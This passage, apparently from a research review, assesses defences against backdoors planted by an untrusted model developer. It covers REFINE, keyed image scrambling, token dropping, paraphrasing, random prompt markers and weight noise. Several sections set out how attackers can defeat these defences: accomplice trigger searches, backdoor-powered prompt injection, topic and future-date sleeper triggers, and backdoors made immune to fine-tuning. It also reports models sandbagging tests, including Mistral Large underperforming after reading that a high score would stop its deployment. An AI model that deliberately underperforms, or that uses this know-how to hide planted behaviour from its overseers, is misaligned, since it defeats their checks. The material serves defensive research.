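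Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, REFINE kept attack success below 2 per cent and reduced clean accuracy by less than 3 points. On the ImageNet subset, attack success stayed below 3 per cent. Clean accuracy there rose for three attacks and fell for four, by up to 4.5 points, according to the paper's figures, although the paper describes it as improved.

These results depend heavily on the relabelling. When the researchers trained the input network without it, so that a cat still had to be classified as a cat, clean accuracy was slightly higher, but BadNets succeeded 70.8 per cent of the time, BATT 72.5 per cent and WaNet 99.5 per cent. Without relabelling, the input network can meet its training objective by leaving images almost unchanged, and the trigger then reaches the classifier. The only attack that still failed was the patch trained on transformed images, which succeeded 1.6 per cent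 of the time. When the researchers kept the relabelling but removed the second loss term, attack success stayed below 6 per cent, but accuracy was up to 2.3 points lower than with the full method.

### Whether the trigger still fires

These low success rates do not by themselves prove that REFINE destroys the trigger. Suppose the developer planted the rule "answer airplane when the patch appears", and the patch survives the input network perfectly. The model answers "airplane", and the deployer translates this as "cat". Attack success counts only answers that are "airplane" after translation, so it is zero. The same would happen with any other target class, because no class keeps its own name in the translation.

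Attack success was 71 per cent without relabelling and almost zero with it. Relabelling forces the input network to change every image thoroughly, which may break the trigger. It also changes the label that a surviving trigger produces. Either effect would be enough to cause the drop, so the comparison doesn't show which one was responsible.

Two other measurements could show whether the trigger is gone or still fires under a new name. One is accuracy on triggered images, which would be high if the trigger were gone and low otherwise. The other is how often the model gives triggered images the renamed target, "cat" in the example. *REFINE* reports neither, even in its appendices. It does show, for BadNets, that transformed images look much the same with and without the patch. In a plot of the model's internal features for one class, triggered and ordinary images also fall in the same cluster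 after the defence. This is reasonable evidence that REFINE removes a small patch. The paper has no similar evidence for WaNet or BATT, whose triggers affect the whole image.

### How much the shuffle hides

For ten classes there are 1,334,961 relabellings in which no class keeps its own name, so the key holds about 20 bits. An attacker rarely needs all of them. Suppose the developer has planted ten triggers, one for each class, and that all of them survive the input network. An accomplice wants the system to answer "cat" and can see its answers. The trigger for "cat" cannot work, and each of the other nine is equally likely to be the right one. Trying them in turn takes

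$$\frac{1+2+\cdots+9}{9} = 5$$

attempts on average and never more than nine. The relabelling stays in force, so the same trigger then works every time. An accomplice who cannot see the answers still has one chance in nine. For this purpose the 20-bit key is worth only about three bits.

With $K$ classes the average is $K/2$ attempts, or 500 for a thousand classes. With two classes the relabelling is not secret, because the only one permitted swaps them. If the bank used REFINE, "approve" would always mean "refuse", so the developer could plant the opposite answer.

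The deployer could make the search harder by training several input networks, each for a different relabelling, and choosing one at random for each query. If the pool were large, the accomplice would need nine attempts on average and would have to start again for the next fraud. Nine is still a small number, so the protection has to come mainly from the input network breaking the triggers.

### An attacker who expects REFINE

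The researchers did test an attacker who knows the method. This attacker first plants the backdoor, then attaches an input network and a random relabelling to the model and trains the model's weights further to minimise

$$L_b + \gamma L_{\text{refine}}.$$

Here $L_b$ is the loss used to plant the backdoor, $L_{\text{refine}}$ is the loss that the deployer will later minimise, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The attacker hopes that if the model already suits REFINE, the deployer's training will have little to change. The attack failed, with a success rate after the defence of 0.98 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1.09 per cent on the ImageNet subset. The extra training also lowered the model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7 to 84.5 per cent before any defence, so a careful deployer might have rejected the model.

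A stronger attacker would choose a different loss. $L_{\text{refine}}$ concerns only clean images, and $L_b$ concerns triggered images that have not passed through an input network, so neither favours triggers that survive the defence. The developer could instead train on triggered images that have passed through input networks for many different relabellings, as Li and colleagues trained on flipped and shrunken images. The test also counted only the original target label, which a trigger that survives the input network cannot produce.

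REFINE does make this stronger attack require much more computation. A developer can draw a new flip or shift for each training image with almost no computation, but each new REFINE transform requires a trained input network, which took 37 minutes on one graphics card. A thousand transforms would take about 25 days on that card. The developer would also have to repeat much of this work as the model's weights changed. Shorter training or a small sample of relabellings might be enough, but the paper does not test either. It finds no effective adaptive attack and acknowledges that a more advanced one may exist because REFINE has no theoretical guarantee.

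### What the deployer has to supply

The deployer trains only once, and the training time is modest. Afterwards the system classified 10,000 small images in 6.3 seconds. The need for data is a bigger problem than training time. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the deployer had plenty of unlabelled images like those the developer had used. With fewer images, attack success stayed below 3 per cent, but accuracy on clean images fell.

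| Share of the CIFAR-10 images available | Clean accuracy with REFINE | BadNets success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.2% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 89.5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 83.9% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 78.0% | 2.9% |

Images from a different collection with the same ten classes gave 88.4 per cent accuracy and 1.4 per cent success.

A deployer with this much data may have a simpler option, which is to replace the model with a newly trained imitation. The researchers also considered a deployer who can query the model but cannot read its weights. This deployer first trains a fresh network, called a surrogate, to imitate the model's scores on clean images, and then uses the surrogate to train REFINE's input network. The surrogate never sees a trigger, so it has little chance to learn one. Six of the seven attacks succeeded on the surrogate at most 4.3 per cent of the time, and its clean accuracy was between 90.4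 and 92.8 per cent. Applying REFINE to the original model gave lower accuracy in all six cases, between 87.8 and 89.8 per cent, so the deployer would do better to use the surrogate, which requires no secret. The exception was WaNet, which succeeded on the surrogate 99.8 per cent of the time, while REFINE reduced its success on the original model to almost zero.

The input network may be doing much of the classification. With a Vision Transformer as the delivered model, REFINE raised clean accuracy from 66–69 per cent to 73–80 per cent. Changing the images before a fixed model processes them would not normally help so much. One explanation is that the deployer trained the input network on images from the model's own training set, where the model's labels are more reliable than on new images. The input network could then learn to recognise the classes and pass the result on in a form that the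 model classifies correctly. That would explain why triggers have little effect, but it would also mean that the deployer had trained much of a new classifier.

Because the delivered model supplies the labels, training can also copy a planted behaviour into the input network. This would happen if the trigger were an ordinary feature that appears in the deployer's own images, such as a particular kind of car. The model would give the planted label to images with that feature, and the input network would learn to do the same.

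### Images scrambled with a secret key

Researchers had used secret keys on images before REFINE, mainly against adversarial examples. AprilPyone and Kiya compared three ways to scramble the blocks of an image, each applied identically to every block. Pixel shuffling reorders the values within a block, bit flipping inverts half of them, and the third method encrypts half of them. Their best classifier kept about 91.5 per cent accuracy under an attack with the wrong key.

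A block of 4 by 4 pixels holds 48 colour values, which allows about $3.2\times10^{13}$ keys for bit flipping. Guessing keys at random did not work, but an attacker who held the model's weights could search step by step. The attacker started with a random key, swapped two of its entries, and kept the swap if the model became more accurate on a batch of 128 images. Ten rounds require at most 11,280 trials. Attacks using the resulting key succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time. The search works because a nearly correct key produces nearly correct answers, so each trial shows whether the attacker is getting closer. The same search failed against pixel shuffling and encryption, where attacks succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time.

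Tests that rely on random guesses can therefore overstate a defence's strength. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) describes another private-key scheme, with an accuracy above 93 per cent under the correct key. Its researchers tried 100,000 random keys and used the ten most promising to build stand-in models for further attacks. The defended classifier still appeared highly robust to these attacks. A guided search would test such a scheme more severely.

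AprilPyone and Kiya also assumed that the attacker never sees the model's answers under the correct key. But a deployed system that automatically scrambles its inputs gives such answers to every user. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) tested attacks in this setting, including Square Attack, which queries the system repeatedly and adjusts the image according to the answers, without needing the key. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

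| System | No attack | Gradient attack without the key | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| One secret key | 97.7% | 93.8% | 0.4% |
| Four keyed models, all averaged | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Four keyed models, random choice of three or four | 98.2% | 98.2% | 76.5% |

Even four fixed secrets gave almost no protection against an attacker who could see the system's answers. Most of the improvement came from randomly choosing which models to average for each query. But there are only five possible choices, so an attacker could probably average out much of the randomness by sending each image several times.

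All these classifiers were trained on scrambled images, and a deployer cannot safely leave that training to an untrusted developer. The developer would need the key, or at least images scrambled with it, and could plant a trigger that works on scrambled images. The deployer could instead fine-tune the delivered model on scrambled images, as Iijima and colleagues did with a pretrained Vision Transformer. This requires labelled data and may not remove a trigger already in the model.

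The structure of the Vision Transformer makes this easy to see. The network cuts an image into patches and multiplies the pixel values $x$ of each patch by the same matrix $E$. If $P$ is a secret shuffle of the pixels within a patch, then

$$Ex = (EP^{-1})(Px).$$

A deployer could therefore reorder the columns of $E$ to match the key and run the model on shuffled images without training or loss of accuracy. But the system would compute the same function as the delivered model, so every trigger would still work. Fine-tuning on shuffled images may learn something close to this reordering. If it does, the key stops an outsider who needs to calculate gradients, but not a behaviour already in the model.

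Some researchers still use keys against adversarial examples, as in the Gmail malware classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that a single round of AES was enough to protect that classifier significantly, but does not claim that it stops every attack.

Several papers from 2026 use keys for privacy instead, so that a remote server can process images without access to the originals. *Secure-by-Disguise* (2026) evaluates medical classifiers trained on images whose blocks the owner has encrypted or multiplied by secret random matrices. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026) applies a key to features extracted from medical images, and separately measures how much protection remains if the server obtains the key. A deployer could run the same kind of test to find out how much a defence against planted behaviour depends on secrecy.

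*Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation without Key Management* (2026) uses a new key for every image. The model's creator fine-tunes the model on images encrypted with many different keys, and it can then process images encrypted with keys that were not used in training. This suits a customer who wants to hide images from a cloud provider, but it would not protect the customer from the model's creator, who could add images containing a trigger to the fine-tuning data and train the model to respond to the trigger under any key.

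## Experiments on language models

A deployer can move an image four pixels to the left without changing what it shows, but text has no equivalent transform, because deleting a single word can reverse an instruction.

### What a deployer can change in a text

The simplest transform deletes or alters characters or tokens at random. It keeps most of the wording, so it works best against long triggers that have to be exact. SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence against jailbreaks (inputs that get an honest model to ignore its safety training), altered random characters in several copies of a prompt and followed the majority of the model's responses. It was aimed especially at the long strings of gibberish that search algorithms produce. If the deployer changes 10 per cent of the characters, a string of 100 characters stays intact about 3 times in 100,000, but the word "scooted" stays intact 48 per cent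 of the time. A developer can plant a trigger that short because training can attach the behaviour to any word.

A deployer who holds the weights can also change how the text is split into tokens. For example, if the model normally receives "scooted" as one token, the deployer could supply it as "sc", "oot" and "ed". The characters and meaning stay the same, so this can disrupt only triggers that depend on particular tokens. A developer who expects it can include several splits in the training data.

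Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but is meant to keep its meaning. One method, back-translation, translates the text into another language and back. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes back-translation through German and states the assumption that rewording removes triggers but preserves the meaning of ordinary prompts. This is plausible when the trigger is a rare word or an odd sentence structure.

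Finally, the deployer can reword or reorder its own instructions around the user's message. This leaves the message unchanged, including any trigger word or topic, so it can only disrupt triggers that depend on layout. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to the length of the prompt or the position of text within it. Random padding would disrupt a trigger that needs an exact length, but not one that responds to every prompt above a certain length, and it might push an ordinary prompt over that length.

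### One prompt under three transforms

Suppose one developer has planted a behaviour triggered by the word "scooted", and another has planted one triggered by the topic of cats. The prompt "My cat scooted under the sofa. How do I coax her out?" matches both triggers.

| Transform | Text after the transform | Word trigger | Topic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop two of the twelve words | My cat scooted under sofa. How do I coax out? | Survives | Survives |
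| Split the rare word differently | My cat sc·oot·ed under the sofa. How do I coax her out? | May fail | Survives |
| Paraphrase | My cat is hiding beneath the couch. How can I get her to come out? | Fails | Survives |

A different draw in the first row would have removed "scooted", but that happens only one time in six. The draw is equally likely to remove "cat", and then the model may give advice about a child. The paraphrase works here because "is hiding" is close enough to "scooted" for this question, but any paraphrase has to mention the cat to get useful advice.

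### Dropping tokens at random

The most direct test of token dropping on a planted behaviour dates from May 2026 and used a masked diffusion language model. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token after another. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, called masks, and fills in many of them at each of several steps. It learns to do this by restoring text in which masks have replaced some tokens.

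Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, planted backdoors by changing the masked diffusion training procedure. In the poisoned examples, the trigger replaced the masks, so the model learned to turn the trigger into the attacker's text. They assumed that the attacker trains and releases the model, as the hostile developer in this report does. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on a standard set of questions and answers. When the prompt contained the trigger "scooted", the model produced the attacker's sentence every time. Another language model graded its answers to ordinary questions, and 82.0 per cent passed, compared with 85.3 per cent for a model fine-tuned without the backdoor.

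The team then randomly removed 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the tokens in each question. At 5 per cent, the attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in most cases. At 10 per cent and above, the attack weakened somewhat, but the models' ordinary answers got much worse. Fewer than 70 per cent of the clean model's answers passed, and fewer than 60 per cent of the backdoored model's did.

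Dropping tokens has so little effect because, if the trigger is a single token, it disappears only when the deployer happens to drop that token.

| Share of tokens dropped | Chance that a one-token trigger remains | Chance that a four-token phrase remains whole |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 81% |
| 10% | 90% | 66% |
| 15% | 85% | 52% |
| 20% | 80% | 41% |

An accomplice can improve these odds by writing the trigger three times. At least one copy then remains 99.2 per cent of the time, even at a 20 per cent dropping rate.

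Taking a majority vote over several shortened copies of a question, as SmoothLLM did with altered copies, would weaken the defence. With 11 copies and 20 per cent of tokens dropped, a one-token trigger remains in most of the copies 98.8 per cent of the time. The vote helps the deployer only if the transform breaks the trigger in more than half of the copies. For a one-token trigger, that would mean dropping more than half of the question's tokens, which would leave little of the question.

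Cao and colleagues also varied the number of steps a smaller diffusion model used to fill in its text, which changes the execution rather than the prompt. The attack succeeded every time at each setting from 32 to 1,024 steps.

### Paraphrasing and its cost

To test paraphrasing as a defence, Cao and colleagues used an emoji as the trigger and had a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reword each prompt. Attack success fell from 100 to 94.9 per cent, while the share of ordinary answers that passed fell from 82.8 to 66.4 per cent, a drop about three times as large.

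This result depends on the choice of trigger. In the paper's worked example, the paraphraser copied the emoji into its output. A rare word such as "scooted" would probably survive paraphrasing less often, and a deployer could instruct the paraphraser to leave out emojis. The test therefore shows that a general-purpose paraphraser is unreliable, but it does not measure how well paraphrasing works against trigger words.

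The loss of usefulness also varies. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tests paraphrasing against instructions that an attacker hides in material the model has to process. Paraphrasing reduced the number of failed tasks from 10 to 5 for a Haiku model, from 45 to 23 for a Llama model, and from 50 to 39 for a Gemini model. Most of Llama's original failures were refusals, which paraphrasing eliminated. But the number of tasks that Llama attempted and got wrong rose from 6 to 22, and for Gemini it rose from 19 to 28. A deployer who counted only completed tasks would miss this increase in wrong answers.

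### Tests on autoregressive models

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested back-translation on four backdoored autoregressive models. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 conversations and poisoned 5 to 20 per cent of them. The table gives attack success without the defence, then with it.

| Model | 5% of conversations poisoned | 20% of conversations poisoned |
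|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 93.8% / 75.8% | 98.6% / 98.5% |
| Mistral | 100% / 97.4% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemma | 100% / 96.2% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.8% / 71.0% | 88.5% / 88.5% |

Back-translation helped a little when the attacker poisoned few conversations but hardly at all at the higher poisoning rate, which a developer who controls the training can choose.

However, these figures provide little evidence about whether back-translation destroys trigger words, because only the user's messages were reworded and the trigger was the word "dormant" in the model's own earlier reply. An accomplice could ask an innocent question about volcanoes, wait for the model to use the word, and then make a harmful request. The experiment suggests that deployers should transform everything the model receives, including its earlier replies. Paraphrasing those replies might turn "dormant" into "inactive",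 for example, which would remove the trigger.

The defence in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, whose certificate an earlier section described, is partly successful. It first searches for the parts of a text whose alteration changes the model's prediction most. It then makes random edits, mostly in those parts, and takes a vote among 20 copies of the model with small random changes to their weights. Concentrating the edits avoids the weakness of uniform dropping, because most edited copies of the text can lose the trigger while keeping most of the sentence.

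With the defence in place on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, 24 to 27 per cent of triggered inputs still produced the planted behaviour across three tasks: judging sentiment, detecting offensive language and sorting news by topic. That rate would be too high for a bank. Accuracy on clean inputs was 89 to 92 per cent.

The text edits contributed only part of the protection. In tests on BERT, an older and smaller language model, removing them raised attack success by 1.2 to 4.5 percentage points, while removing the changes to the weights raised it by 2.9 to 10.3 points. All these tasks require the model to choose a label, so the defence can take a majority vote among the copies' answers. If the copies instead produced twenty different essays or programs, there would be no obvious majority.

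### Trying every token instead

A deployer who suspects a single trigger word does not have to rely on chance to remove it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, mask each token of the prompt in turn and measure how much the model's predicted answer changes. They multiply this influence by a second score,

$$\frac{m}{m+c},$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model assigns to the token given the rest of the prompt, and $m$ is the probability it assigns when the whole prompt is masked. A word that suits its context has a high $c$ and so a low score. If "scooted" has a probability of 0.0001 without context and 0.00001 in a question about tax, its score is 0.91. A token that strongly affects the answer and does not belong in the sentence is probably a trigger.

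Across 40 backdoored diffusion models, including models with Cao and colleagues' backdoor, the method detected 99.3 per cent of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of clean ones. STRIP, an older method that perturbs the input and checks whether the prediction stays stable, caught fewer than 10 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, compared with the 5 per cent that random flagging would have caught.

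Once the method has found the trigger, the deployer can train the model to give the same answer with and without it. This reduced the average attack success rate from 95 to 1 per cent and hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers. The deployer needed only 512 unlabelled prompts and no secret.

The researchers also tested an attack in which the developer knows part of the method and trains the model to hide the trigger's influence on its first predictions. This mostly disabled the trigger, reducing attack success from 82 to 6 per cent. Common trigger words such as "please" did not escape detection either. But the second score depends on the trigger being out of place, so it may miss one that fits the context, such as "cat" in a question about cats. The method also relies on filling in blanks anywhere in a text, which diffusion models can do but autoregressive models cannot directly do.

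### Random prompt layouts

In language-model security, the closest thing to a secret key is a defence that protects honest models against injected instructions. Many applications put the user's text between fixed markers, such as brackets, and tell the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker who knows the markers can type a closing bracket, add a command and open a new bracket, so the command seems to come from the application.

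Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, choose the markers at random for each request. The application draws a pair from a list, places it around the user's text and names the pair in its instructions to the model. Suppose the list has $n$ pairs, a correct guess always succeeds, and an attack with the wrong markers succeeds with average probability $q$. An attacker who knows the list but not the draw then succeeds with probability

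$$P=\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{n}\,q.$$

With 100 pairs and $q = 5$ per cent, an attacker who knows the list but not the draw succeeds 5.95 per cent of the time. Keeping the list secret as well lowers this by about one percentage point, to about 5 per cent. Keeping the draw secret lowers the success rate by about 94 points, as a secret key should, since by assumption an attacker who knew the draw would always succeed.

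The team tested the defence with 1,200 attack texts on an application that summarises what the user writes. Attacks succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9 per cent on GPT-4, 4.3 per cent on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2 per cent on Llama 3. The random choice took 0.06 milliseconds per request.

The formula allows the attacker only one guess per message, but an attacker who knows the list could paste every closing marker into one message, including the right one. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaces the fixed list with a new pair of markers generated for each request. This lowered the success rate of one attack, which combined altered spelling with urgent language, from 88 to 38 per cent on Llama 3.3. Another attack leaked the markers in 46.7 per cent of trials with the fixed list and in none with the new pairs.

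These success rates may understate what a determined attacker can do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injected instructions, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

A hostile developer poses a different problem, because the application has to give the model the markers it has randomly chosen. These markers are meant to help the model ignore commands in the user's text, but a backdoored model can use them to find those commands, or disregard the markers.

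Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, trained three open models to obey any instruction enclosed by a trigger phrase by poisoning 2 per cent of the training examples. On a test in which the injected instruction delivered a phishing message, the attack succeeded every time against three defences that add fixed reminders or markers to the prompt. A stronger defence, which trains the model to prefer the user's instruction, held ordinary injected instructions to at most 0.4 per cent success, but the triggered ones still succeeded at least 97.8 per cent of the time. None of these defences was random, but random markers rely on the same obedience to the application's instructions, which the developer had trained the models to abandon when the trigger appears.

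### Triggers made of meaning

Paraphrasing cannot remove a trigger that depends on the text's topic, whichever key the deployer draws. If the developer has planted a behaviour that appears whenever the model is asked about a certain politician, a faithful paraphrase of such a question still triggers it.

A deployer can avoid this only by changing the meaning of the text. Replacing the politician's name with "Person A" might hide the topic, but the model would then have to answer without the name. That is acceptable for some tasks, such as correcting grammar, but not for summarising the politician's record. Even with the name replaced, the rest of the text may identify the person.

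Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, study this kind of trigger, assuming that the attacker is the developer. In one of their attacks, the developer takes questions about a chosen topic, adds a hidden instruction, such as one to describe a politician negatively, and has a capable model answer them. The developer then deletes the hidden instruction and trains the target model on the original questions and the slanted answers. Afterwards, ordinary questions about the politician are enough to produce the slant.

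In more than 1,000 evaluations, triggers based on meaning were generally better than trigger words at producing negative bias, and positive bias was difficult to produce with either kind. The two defences in the study weakened the backdoors, but they either made the model much less useful or required heavy computation. One defence fine-tunes the suspect model and the other compares its output with that of a second model that the deployer trusts, but neither transforms the text.

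This attack also needs no accomplice, because an ordinary user unknowingly sets it off by asking about the politician. A secret key is meant to stop someone from tailoring an input to the transform, which nobody is trying to do here.

Paraphrasing also preserves dates, including the year that triggers the sleeper agents. The deployer could remove the date or replace it with a random earlier one, at least for tasks in which the date is irrelevant. But a model can also infer the date from the events a text mentions, and Price and colleagues (2024) used future events as the trigger. A developer could use such a trigger to make a model behave well during testing, when every document describes events covered in its training data, and change its behaviour once users discuss later news. To hide this trigger, the deployer would have to remove later news from users' prompts, even when they ask about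 it.

### What a secret key would add

With random token dropping, an accomplice who knew which positions the deployer was about to delete would put the trigger somewhere else and succeed every time. Keeping the positions secret lowers the success rate of a one-token trigger to between 80 and 95 per cent at the dropping rates that Cao and colleagues tested. If the accomplice repeats the trigger three times, secrecy lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point.

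Paraphrasing may offer more protection. If an accomplice knows the deployer's paraphrasing program and its random numbers, they can run the program themselves and search for a message whose paraphrase contains the trigger word. Keeping the random numbers secret prevents that search, so the accomplice needs a message that works under many possible paraphrases. The developer can help by training the model to respond to likely rewordings of the trigger as well. Eventually the model responds to the trigger's meaning rather than to specific words, and secrecy no longer helps.

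A transform can also have a large secret key and give no protection. For example, the deployer could secretly renumber all the tokens in the model's vocabulary and reorder the model's internal table of tokens to match, but every planted behaviour would remain, as it does when a Vision Transformer's input matrix is reordered to match shuffled pixels. Random self-reduction would hide the question from the model completely, but nobody knows a general way to apply it to language.

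No study appears to have tested a keyed transform, unknown to the developer, against a planted behaviour in a large language model. The experiments with random markers keep the draw secret but use honest models. The experiments with dropping, paraphrasing and back-translation use backdoored models, but the backdoors were not trained to survive the particular transform, and the experiments do not compare an attacker who knows the draw with one who does not. How much secrecy helps for language models, and how well a developer could do by preparing for every transform that might be drawn, have therefore not been measured.

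## Experiments that change the weights or the hardware

A deployer who holds the weights can alter the model instead of the prompt, which avoids the risk that rewording changes the prompt's meaning. The simplest method is to add a small random number to every weight. The list of these numbers is the secret key, which nobody could guess. This helps only if the planted behaviour is more fragile than the model's ordinary skills. That seems plausible, because a model learns ordinary skills from many examples, while a planted behaviour may depend on a mechanism that the developer added late and that few inputs use.

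### What "fragile" has to mean

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the last layer of a classifier, where a table of weights $W$ turns a list of internal features $z$ into one score for each class. Suppose a trigger adds $\delta$ to the features, and the deployer adds noise $E$, whose entries are independent draws of width $\sigma$. The scores become

$$(W+E)(z+\delta) = W(z+\delta) + E(z+\delta).$$

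The noise moves each score by a random amount of typical size $\sigma\|z+\delta\|$ with the trigger and $\sigma\|z\|$ without it. The gap between two scores moves by about $\sqrt2$ times as much. An answer stays the same if its margin, the gap between the top two scores, is large compared with this movement. The noise therefore changes triggered answers more often than ordinary ones only if triggered answers have smaller margins relative to the length of their feature vectors.

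For example, suppose the features have length 10 with or without the trigger, $\sigma$ is 0.2, and the margin is 6 for ordinary answers and 2 for triggered ones. With two classes, the noise reverses 1.7 per cent of ordinary answers and 24 per cent of triggered ones, so the trigger still works about three times in four. If the developer triples the trigger's margin, it becomes as robust as the ordinary answers. Averaging over many draws would cancel the noise here too.

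Noise in earlier layers has less regular effects, so whether planted behaviours really are fragile is a matter for experiment.

### Noise that reveals hidden skill

The best evidence that they are comes from work on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of language models and measured their test scores. They raised the noise width from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated the sweep with five sets of random draws. They calculated an improvement ratio, which is the best score at any noise level divided by the score without noise.

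Some models were told to answer wrongly. Others were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large was told to do its best, but it was also shown a developer's note saying that a high score in arithmetic would prevent its deployment.

| Model | Reason for underperforming | Test | Ratio when trying | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
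| Llama 3 8B | Instruction | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction | Hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3 medium | Instruction | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B | Password lock | Hazardous knowledge | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Password lock | School mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | Developer's note | School mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

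Noise raised the scores of underperforming models in every pairing of model and test. Two noisy versions of Mistral Large answered all 30 mathematics problems correctly, up from two thirds without noise. Their written reasoning no longer mentioned the developer's note. Mistral Large's underperformance was also easy to disturb without noise, since it disappeared when the researchers deleted the prompt's phrase about its answers being monitored.

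A single sweep was often enough. For Llama 3 8B, 61 per cent of sweeps gave a higher ratio than the same model ever reached when it wasn't sandbagging. For the password-locked Mistral model, all of them did, and the average across models and tests was 82 per cent. But each sweep covers about a hundred noise levels, and finding the best level requires the correct answers.

Tice and colleagues wanted to reveal a hidden ability, which is easier than disarming a trigger. They needed only one noisy version of the model to do well, and they could identify it from the test scores. A deployer who draws a secret key needs nearly every draw to work, and cannot pick out a good draw by testing because the trigger never appears in the tests. The password-locked models also work the opposite way from a backdoor. They behave badly by default and the secret phrase switches that behaviour off, so every ordinary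 test question exposes the behaviour that the noise has to disrupt.

### An auditing game

Noise did less well against models built to avoid detection. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest with ten test models, five in a practice game and five in the final. A red team secretly trained some of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. It gave others odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team had to say which models were underperforming and on which tasks.

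The blue team lost the final. It classified one model of five correctly at first, and two of five once it was allowed to train the models. The researchers tried weight noise only after the game, when they knew the answers, on the final's two underperforming models, Cedar and Oak.

On tasks where these models were underperforming, the average improvement ratio was 1.094, compared with 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but small compared with the variation between tasks. In the same researchers' tests, models that were merely told to underperform had typically doubled their scores. Noise raised Cedar's score by as much as a quarter on two tests, but it often raised the score when the password was present too. Taylor and colleagues judged the method unreliable. They also already knew which models were underperforming, so even the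 modest success is weak evidence of how the blue team would have done with it.

Training worked much better. A single correct example of a task restored full performance on that task in every underperforming model. Examples from other tasks did not always help. Cedar underperformed broadly, and training it on one task usually improved the others. Oak underperformed only on a set of computer-security challenges, and training it on a different task raised its score on that task by 7 per cent but did not improve its security score. A backdoor with a rare trigger is more like Oak's underperformance than Cedar's, and the deployer cannot supply the right example without knowing the trigger.

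### Noise against a trigger

Eggen and colleagues tested weight noise directly against planted behaviours in image classifiers. In their setup, the developer chooses two classes, such as ships and trucks, finds the direction in the model's internal features that best separates them, and strengthens the final layer's response along that direction. The trigger is a faint pattern that pushes a ship's features towards those of a truck.

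Acting as the deployer, they added Gaussian noise of various widths to the model's parameters, accepting at most a 5 per cent loss of accuracy on clean images. The table gives five of their 16 cases. The clean-model column shows how often the same triggered images fool a model without the backdoor.

| Network and classes | Clean model | Backdoored model | Backdoored model with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
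| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 85% |
| ResNet-18, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 89% |
| ResNet-18, erythroblast to basophil (blood cells) | 49% | 90% | 55% |
| Vision Transformer, basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 93% |
| Vision Transformer, truck to car | 80% | 90% | 84% |

With noise, attack success ranged from 55 to 100 per cent, and its average over all 16 cases fell from 93 to 83 per cent. The triggered images fooled the clean models 53 per cent of the time on average, so the backdoor had added about 40 percentage points, of which noise removed only about ten. In the BERT tests described earlier, random weight changes also contributed at most about ten points.

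These figures include any benefit from secrecy, because the researchers designed each trigger for the delivered model without knowing the noise. An adaptive attacker would probably do better by adding new random noise to the weights at each training step.

This backdoor survives because it uses the direction between ships and trucks, which the model needs for its ordinary work, rather than a separate, delicate mechanism. Noise strong enough to blur that direction would also make the model confuse real ships with real trucks. The starting premise fails whenever a developer can build the planted behaviour from the model's ordinary skills.

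### Behaviours built to last

A developer can also protect a separate mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can make any network immune to gradient descent by placing three identical copies of it side by side and adding a final unit that outputs the majority of their three yes-or-no answers. This makes the network about three times as large.

Gradient descent changes each weight according to how the output would respond if that weight alone moved slightly. Each weight in the three copies affects only one vote, and the other two votes always outnumber it. The weights of the final unit can also move slightly without changing the majority. Every gradient is therefore zero, so training leaves the weights unchanged whatever data or objective the deployer chooses.

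Their signature backdoor usually has this protection already. The deployer cannot forge a signature, so the checking circuit rejects every input in the deployer's training data. If the circuit ends in a unit that outputs zero whenever the check fails, small changes to the circuit's weights do not affect the output, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent does not change them.

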